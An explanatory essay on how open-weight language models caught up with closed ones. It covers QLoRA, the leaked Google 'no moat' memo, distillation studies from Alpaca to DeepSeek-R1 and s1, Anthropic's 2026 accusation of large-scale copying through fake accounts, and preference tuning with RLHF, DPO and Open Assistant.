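Quantisation at first helped people run models but not train them. Each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount, and because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, rounding would erase most of these changes. Ordinary fine-tuning at 16 bits needed more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, or 12 bytes per weight, because the computer must store each weight's latest correction and a record of earlier ones as well as the weight itself.

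Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, avoided the problem by keeping the frozen weights at 4 bits and training only LoRA's two tables, B and A, at 16 bits. Each layer then uses

expand(W₄) + BA

where W₄ is the 4-bit table of weights and "expand" converts it back to 16 bits. The program expands a layer only when it needs it for a calculation, so the full 16-bit model never has to fit in memory. The tiny corrections all go into B and A, which have enough precision to hold them.

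Dettmers and colleagues also changed the rounding. Most weights in a trained model are close to zero, so evenly spacing the 16 available values wastes some of them on large numbers that rarely occur. Their format, NF4, puts more of the values near zero. Across models of up to 13 billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 34.3 with evenly spaced values and 27.4 with NF4. They quantised the scales too, which saved another 3 gigabytes on the largest LLaMA.

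These changes cut the memory for fine-tuning LLaMA-65B to under 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional graphics card. The loss of precision did little harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, LLaMA models fine-tuned with LoRA at 16 bits and at 4 bits both averaged about 53%.

QLoRA can still save memory after training if the user keeps the learned changes, BA, separate from the model's weights. Dettmers and colleagues did this, and they list their 13-billion-parameter chatbot at 10 gigabytes, against 26 for Vicuna at 16 bits. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) says that QLoRA saves no memory after training, because the program must convert the model back to high precision before adding the changes. This is true if the user merges BA permanently into the weights.

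Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train chatbots they called Guanaco. The 33-billion version trained in under 12 hours on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the 65-billion version in 24 hours on a professional one. With GPT-4 as the judge, Guanaco-65B earned 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. ChatGPT did slightly better on a larger set of 953 questions. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that QLoRA could produce chatbots that rival ChatGPT, but warned that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were untrustworthy. Guanaco also gave confident wrong answers to obscure questions, such as naming the wrong singer when asked who had popularised an old song.

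### The argument of the "no moat" memo

Patel and Ahmad published the memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. They had received the document through a public chat server, and said they had verified it but disagreed with it. The next day, in Bloomberg's *‘We have no secret sauce’*, Love, Metz and Alba (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google. He had posted the memo internally in early April, and colleagues had shared it thousands of times. Its timeline runs to 15 April, so he probably kept adding to it after posting it.

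The memo was one engineer's view, and Google never adopted it as policy. Roth's *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real* reports that in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. The memo touched on an ongoing dispute inside the company. The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race* connects the memo with a reported decision in February by Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, that researchers could publish their work only after it had gone into a product.

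Sernau argued that a LoRA update for a popular model size cost about $100 and took less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea could try it. One person could also train a model to follow instructions, and others could then add dialogue or reasoning. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch loses all of these improvements. Sernau concluded that small models that improve every few days would overtake large ones that improve slowly.

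He also argued that customers would not pay Google for a model with restrictions if a free one without them was about as good. He thought secrecy would not help, because researchers regularly left Google for its competitors and took their knowledge with them.

Sernau's evidence was the series of projects that followed the leak, together with Stable Diffusion, which he thought had made DALL-E increasingly irrelevant. He also used a chart from Vicuna's developers, which Willison (2023) described in *Leaked Google document*. With ChatGPT's score as 100%, LLaMA-13B scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's chatbot Bard 93%. Sernau added labels that put three weeks between LLaMA and Vicuna, but the actual gap was almost five.

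The chart does not show improvements adding up, though. Vicuna's developers started from Meta's base model instead of building on Alpaca. They also fine-tuned all of its weights, so Vicuna's score is not evidence for LoRA. GPT-4 did the grading, a method Sernau himself called suspect. He was less careful about Koala, claiming in a heading that real people could not tell it from ChatGPT. According to the figure below it, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, and ChatGPT still had a slight edge.

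Sernau recommended that Google work with outside developers instead of competing with them. He said the company should make it easier for others to connect their software to its products, put more effort into models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and publish the weights of some small models. Google would lose some control, he argued, but would own the platform others built on, as it did with Android and Chrome. He thought Meta had gained this position by accident, with thousands of people now improving its model for free.

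### How the memo's claims turned out

Sernau was right that small models would improve quickly and that many people would want to run and alter them. Gerganov's llama.cpp became a standard tool for doing so, and its team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Later that year, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could interpret another model's raw weights. Soon afterward, Willison got Qwen 3.8 27B to do the same on his laptop. He tried only one of the researchers' examples, but no model that ran on a laptop in 2023 could have done nearly as well.

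His qualification, "pound for pound", was also fair, since LLaMA-65B beat PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, on most tests of common sense. But he also wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. On the school mathematics problems, PaLM solved 56.5% and LLaMA-13B solved 17.8%.

The $100 also excludes the cost of training the base model. Presser put the price of renting one of the processors Meta used at about two dollars an hour. At that rate, renting 2,048 of them for 21 days would cost about $2 million, not counting failed runs and salaries. Volunteers could work so cheaply because Meta had already paid to train the base model.

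Fast iteration did not make up for size either. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned each LLaMA model on eight different datasets and tested the results on MMLU:

| LLaMA model | Without fine-tuning | Best of eight fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.1 | 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| 33 billion | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| 65 billion | 63.4 | 63.9 |

At each size, even the best fine-tuned version scored lower on MMLU than the next larger model without fine-tuning. MMLU tests knowledge and is a poor measure of how pleasant a chatbot is to use. Each version also had only one round of fine-tuning, so the scores don't rule out gains from stacking many rounds. But Sernau expected fine-tuning to close this kind of gap.

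The idea that giant models slow a company down has held up worst. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the British software consultancy Scott Logic, puts a single training run at about $4 million for GPT-3, $79 million for GPT-4 and $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Open-weight models have grown too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz gives 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Even the 104 billion parameters that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses at a time are five times the size Sernau recommended. As he expected, people still build on other people's weights. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its model on Kimi, but it started from one of the largest open models available.

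His prediction about customers applied only if the free model was comparable in quality, which was seldom true in 2023. Closed models led by an enormous margin that year on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, according to Tunguz. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the best open and closed models were nearly level for most of a year. OpenAI and Anthropic still increased their revenue faster than almost any technology company before them, as Scott Logic notes. Downloaded weights are free, but somebody has to buy or rent the hardware and keep the model running. The Verge had expected in March 2023 that ordinary users would choose convenience over privacy and lower cost.

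He was closer to being right about secrecy. OpenAI introduced its o1 model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish how it had trained it. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1's scores on reasoning tests about four months later. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with a great deal of computing power, so it was very different from the hobbyists with laptops described in the memo.

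In February 2024 Google did one of the things Sernau had recommended and released Gemma, open-weight models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. There is no evidence that his memo was the reason. Google kept selling access to its larger Gemini models, whose weights it has never published.

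## How close does copying a closed model's answers bring an open one?

Several teams that built chat assistants after LLaMA's leak got their training examples from a stronger model instead of paying people to write them. In this method, called distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many requests, then fine-tunes a weaker model to give similar answers. Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

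Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers some abilities much better than others. If it transferred everything, no closed model could keep its lead for long, because anyone can buy its answers. In 2023, models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's writing style but little of its knowledge. Since 2025, they have become much better at maths by copying the written-out reasoning of stronger models.

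The student learns one token at a time. For each of the teacher's answers, its training error is

error = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student assigned to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second token given the first, and so on. A token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the error, and one with a low probability adds a lot, so training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's wording.

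Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token, which passes on more information than copying answers does. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, a teacher might give 90% to Dodoma and 8% to Dar es Salaam, the largest city, but someone who copies a chatbot's answers sees only "Dodoma". For this reason, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls it inaccurate to use "distillation" for copying answers, but the usage is now common.

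### Alpaca, Vicuna and "90% of ChatGPT quality"

To train Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 requests and answers written by people. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, which generated 52,000 different requests with answers for less than $500 in fees. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on this data took three hours on eight data-centre graphics processors and cost less than $100.

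Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and used everyday requests, such as writing emails, which depend more on fluent writing than on knowledge. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, which was true only until 1974. Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' answers to develop competitors.

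Vicuna's developers, a group called LMSYS, did not have to pay for answers because they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT (*Vicuna*, 2023). Training took a day on eight graphics processors. Renting spare capacity that the cloud company could take back at any time cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version from about $1,000 to $300.

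LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. For this figure, LMSYS had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories and kept ten from each. GPT-4 then scored two chatbots' answers to each question side by side, each out of ten. Over the 80 questions, ChatGPT scored 693 points and Vicuna 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's total.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
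| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's total score depended heavily on which model it was paired with. The same answers scored 66 points higher beside Alpaca's than beside ChatGPT's, a larger gap than the 55 points by which ChatGPT beat Vicuna. The other percentages in the chart that the "no moat" memo used also depend on these pairings. The 68% shown for LLaMA, for example, is its share of Vicuna's score (513/694) multiplied by Vicuna's share of ChatGPT's (92%).

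The percentage also makes weak models look better than they were. Even LLaMA-13B, a base model that often failed to follow instructions, got 68%, so a score of 92% does not mean a model had nine-tenths of ChatGPT's ability. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and maths.

### Style copied better than knowledge

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much of ChatGPT's ability such copying transferred. Most of them had just built Koala, one of the $100 chat models. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens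 of this text.

The first results looked excellent. The researchers showed 71 online workers pairs of answers to 255 new requests, one from ChatGPT and one from a copy, without naming the models. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave similar ratings but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to improve them.

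Gudibande and colleagues then gave the copies tests with known answers: MMLU, short programming tasks, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. On every test, the copies did no better than the base model, and sometimes they did worse. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT answered 31% correctly, the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Training added to LLaMA | 7 billion | 13 billion |
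|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 quiz questions written and answered by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

Training on general conversations made both models less accurate, but a few thousand examples of the right kind closed more than half of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT. Copying one narrow skill was therefore much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

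The workers had overrated the copies because the copies sounded like ChatGPT. The researchers measured this by comparing each model's answers with one of ChatGPT's. They also compared ChatGPT with itself by asking it the same question twice:

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
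| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the best copy laid out its answer like ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but almost everything in it was wrong. A non-expert would have had trouble noticing the errors. The researchers had also removed coding requests from the human test because the workers could not judge them reliably.

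Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its first stage of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express that knowledge. LLaMA's first stage used about a trillion tokens, while their fine-tuning used at most 150 million. They added that copying a model with more knowledge could be harmful, because a model trained to state facts it has not learned may learn to guess.

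Gudibande and colleagues recommended building better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. Dettmers and colleagues' MMLU scores for fine-tuned LLaMA models support this advice. But Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged limits to their evidence. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, and the researchers had tried only copying answers, although a strong model can help in other ways, such as by judging a weaker model's attempts.

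### Copying worked solutions

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long solutions before they answer. They try an approach, check the result and go back if it fails. DeepSeek taught R1 to do this mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, then tested whether smaller models could learn the skill by copying. They used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models of several sizes on them, with no reinforcement learning of the students. Three of the tests they ran are especially useful here:

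- AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- MATH has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a doctoral student. People with doctorates in those subjects answered about 70% correctly.

For comparison, the table includes GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, and Alibaba's own assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *s1*.

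| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, copying R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion, copying R1 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, copying R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, copying R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Alibaba's Qwen assistant, 32 billion | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
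| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student solved almost three times as many AIME problems as Alibaba's assistant of the same size. The student closed about 86% of the gap between that assistant and R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH and 58% on GPQA Diamond, which needs more scientific knowledge.

Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests. But it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and solved only half as many programming problems as GPT-4o. The maths scores also slightly overstate the method's benefit at small sizes, because the 1.5- and 7-billion students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in maths.

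DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on maths, code and science problems with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the student of the same size that had copied R1. Guo and colleagues say copying also needed far less computing power, but they expect that going beyond existing models will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

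### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues tried to find out how little copying is enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly maths, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a solution to each one with its reasoning. They removed badly formatted questions and every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions, covering 50 subjects and favouring those with long solutions.

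Fine-tuning Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre graphics processors. The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, up from 26.7% before fine-tuning. Its score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond.

The researchers also used a trick they called budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the program added the word "Wait" to its text to keep it going. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after the "Wait" and found the third. Budget forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7%, close to the 60.0% of Gemini, the teacher, but the gain was two problems on a 30-problem test. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) attributed most of the reported benefit of longer reasoning to a different step, in which the program cut the reasoning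 short. This lowered scores, so allowing the normal length again looked like an improvement.

Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME and took 394 hours of processor time, compared with 50.0% and 7 hours for the smaller set. The difference in score is one problem, too little to show that the extra data helped. A random 1,000 examples gave only 36.7%, so how the smaller set was selected probably mattered.

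The model that graded the 1,000 copied solutions judged only 53.6% of them correct. The researchers kept the others on purpose because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The student model therefore cannot have improved mainly by memorising right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's first stage of training had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this explanation.

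An experiment by DeepSeek gives some support to the idea that a base model can learn to reason at greater length without a teacher. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its makers could not have trained it on solutions from models like o1. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version.

Training on a thousand examples left room for improvement, however. The student of the same size that copied R1 scored 72.6% on AIME with 800 times as many examples. Part of the difference is probably due to the teacher, because Gemini itself scored only 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues' next version, trained on solutions from R1, was also better than the first.

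### Which abilities copy well

Copying works best for abilities that require little new knowledge, such as tone, layout and following instructions. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers also picked up its caution and produced less toxic text than their base models.

Maths problems are also well suited to copying, because the problem usually contains most of what is needed to solve it. A student model that learns to work carefully can make better use of what it already knows, but careful work cannot produce the name of a capital city it never learned. In the training example "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma", only the last word carries the fact, and learning it doesn't help with the capital of Myanmar. A long maths solution contains hundreds of tokens that demonstrate general habits, such as testing a result on a small case, that the student can use on other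 problems.

*DeepSeek-R1*'s results fit this account. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but beat it on GPQA Diamond with 65.2%. Larger models can store more facts, which help more with science questions than with competition maths. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including some trained to copy R1, and found that reasoning for longer did not help on questions that depend on knowledge.

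Another likely reason for the contrast with 2023 is that the students were much better to begin with. Alibaba's Qwen assistant solved 84% of the MATH problems before anyone fine-tuned it on reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that copying would work well with a strong enough base model. The later studies also trained on copied solutions to the kinds of problems in the tests, much as the 2023 study improved factual answers by training on quiz questions. They show that a student can come close to its teacher in a chosen field, a much narrower achievement than matching it at everything.

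### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies

Researchers copied closed models openly in 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, of doing so secretly and on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

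| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools and control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within a day.

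The companies allegedly wanted more than finished answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already given, which would have produced the same kind of text as R1's solutions. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had noted that they did not test this use of a strong model. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions so that Chinese censors would accept them, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

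Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its announcement describes this evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the accusation to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China.

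Using fake accounts would break Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as part of a years-old dispute over which kinds of copying are fraud and which are standard practice. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic may itself have trained on text from DeepSeek's models, but does not treat them as established.

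Some copying is unintentional. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they say DeepSeek did not add such answers on purpose at that stage. Any developer that trains on recent web pages is likely to pick up some of its competitors' answers.

Anthropic also warns that illegally copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues, however, found that their copies of ChatGPT inherited its general caution. Both can be true, because a developer can leave refusals out of the training examples, and some of a closed service's protection comes from filters outside the model.

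### How much computing power does copying save?

Anthropic's counts show how much text the companies may have collected, but not how much their models improved. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether copying could make up for a smaller computing budget, since Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It guessed, with little confidence, that copying a stronger model could cut the compute needed to reach a similar level of general ability severalfold, but not tenfold.

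The evidence is thin. On MATH, the Qwen students that copied R1 did as well as ordinary models trained with a hundred or more times as much compute. On GPQA Diamond they matched models trained with only several times as much, so the benefit depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, an Ai2 model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Copying was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction in tokens due to copying. OpenAI's "mini" models also copied larger models and probably have several times fewer parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

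Epoch AI says the models distilled from R1 learned from its full output probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get from a closed service. Guo and colleagues instead describe ordinary fine-tuning on R1's written output, which requires only the text. That text has to include the reasoning, though, and a closed service can hide it.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained student models on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, it estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many, through the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges. On the same assumption, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would yield only 1.5 billion, so the accusation is much weaker evidence that copying Claude mattered to DeepSeek's models than to MiniMax's.

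Copying has limits that training on more answers does not remove. Epoch AI expects that a model a hundred times smaller than the one it copies could not match its range of abilities. Leading companies can also reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. Finally, learning to complete long tasks with software usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by its own trial and error, and copying cannot replace this.

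### Did Moonshot copy its way to Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 intensified the dispute in July 2026 because it came closer to the best closed models than any open-weight model since R1. Lambert, who used to build the Olmo models at Ai2, argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that copying closed American models explained at most a small part of K3's quality. He cited its high rankings and Moonshot's claim that changes to its design and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

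The rankings are weak evidence either way, because a model that copied the leaders successfully would also rank close to them, and Lambert notes that a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. The design changes are better evidence, because Moonshot could not have learned how to build a more efficient network from Claude's answers about coding. But a company can both design efficiently and copy, and Lambert does not estimate how much each contributed. He also argues that catching up costs less than inventing the next method, so a company can follow closely without copying anyone's answers.

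The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the opposite view and accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked this to a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, in which K3 did much worse at hacking tasks than the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill. The institutes switched such filters off when they tested the American models, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach, let alone copy.

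That explanation fits how distillation works, but it is The Decoder's inference. The test measured only what the models could do. Moonshot might simply have trained K3 less on hacking than on general coding. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which Anthropic's February accusation did not cover, scored even lower than K3. Without access to K3's training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of its coding ability came from Claude.

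## Can volunteers and small teams do the tuning that AI companies do?

OpenAI made ChatGPT a useful assistant partly by training it on examples of good answers. It also had people compare its models' own answers, then trained the models to produce the kind people preferred. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, at first required hired workers and a training procedure that outsiders found hard to run.

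By the end of 2023, small teams could do similar tuning in a few hours, because researchers had simplified the mathematics and GPT-4 could compare the models' answers. The resulting chat models came close to ChatGPT in ordinary conversation but stayed well behind in maths and programming. A newer kind of tuning teaches models to complete long coding tasks, but it takes equipment that volunteers don't have. In 2026 the coding company Cursor applied it to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the tuned model came close to the best closed models on Cursor's own test.

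### Learning from comparisons

Judging which of two answers is better is usually easier than writing a good one. Many people can tell which of two poems about the chemical elements is funnier, though few could write either. OpenAI's method for GPT-3, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, uses both kinds of work:

1. Hired workers write good answers to a set of requests, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them.
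2. The tuned model writes several answers to each of many requests, and workers rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For each pair of answers in the second step, the reward model's training error is

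error = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability, much as the chess rating formula does. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, this amounts to predicting a 73% chance that people would make that choice, and the error is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the chance is 27% and the error is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so workers never have to score an answer themselves.

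OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, so rankings for 33,000 requests gave OpenAI at least 198,000 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so some of the reward model's mistakes reflect disagreement among people.

In the third step, training raises the average value of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

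where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step began. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model may find strange answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model has learned only from answers of the ordinary kind.

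Outsiders struggled most with this step. It requires running several large models at once and generating new answers throughout training. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is also often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a public chat model that someone else had trained this way and found no settings at which it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters.

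### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), merges the second and third steps. It starts from the fact that the goal of the third step has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model, π*, gives each answer its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) adds up these products over every possible answer, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. It is hopelessly expensive to compute, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

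r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward model's error uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing the ideal model with the one in training leaves an error that needs no separate reward model:

error = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

In this formula, y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and an answer's reward is how much more likely training has made it.

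When training starts, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance is 50% and the error is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer 100 times more likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the logarithms become 4.6 and −4.6. With β = 0.1, their difference multiplied by β is 0.92, so the predicted chance rises to 72% and the error falls to 0.34. For an answer of 200 tokens, a hundredfold increase in probability means raising the probability of each token by about 2.3% on average.

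The formula also gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. Without this weighting, raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones could wreck the model.

DPO reduced the computing the method requires because the developer trains one model instead of two and the model writes no new answers during training. The work resembles ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed file of comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with more stable training.

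Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries in 36% of cases and PPO in 26%. DPO's inventors ran these tests themselves, on models with at most 6 billion parameters, and did little to adjust DPO's settings.

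### Open Assistant's volunteers

DPO still needs comparisons between responses, and in early 2023 few were public. The Open Assistant project asked volunteers to make them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

The project's website divided the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write a request, answer one as the assistant, reply as the user, rate a message or rank a set of answers. Several people ranked each set, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method that gives priority to the strongest majorities.

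Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards, but many of the points depended on how others rated their messages. Moderators used a "Trollboard" of the people with the most complaints and downvotes to find troublemakers. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned users who pasted in ChatGPT's answers. An automatic detector gave deleted messages an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for those the project kept.

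But the data was uneven. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consisted of a single request that nobody had answered, and only 10,968 were complete. English and Spanish dominated, and a small number of people wrote a large share of the messages. Of the 226 contributors surveyed, 201 were men.

Kilcher and colleagues built Open Assistant's model by fine-tuning Pythia-12B, an open model from EleutherAI. People compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and called 16.4% of the 7,042 comparisons ties. Open Assistant's model won 48.3% of the remaining 5,889, so it seems nearly equal to ChatGPT.

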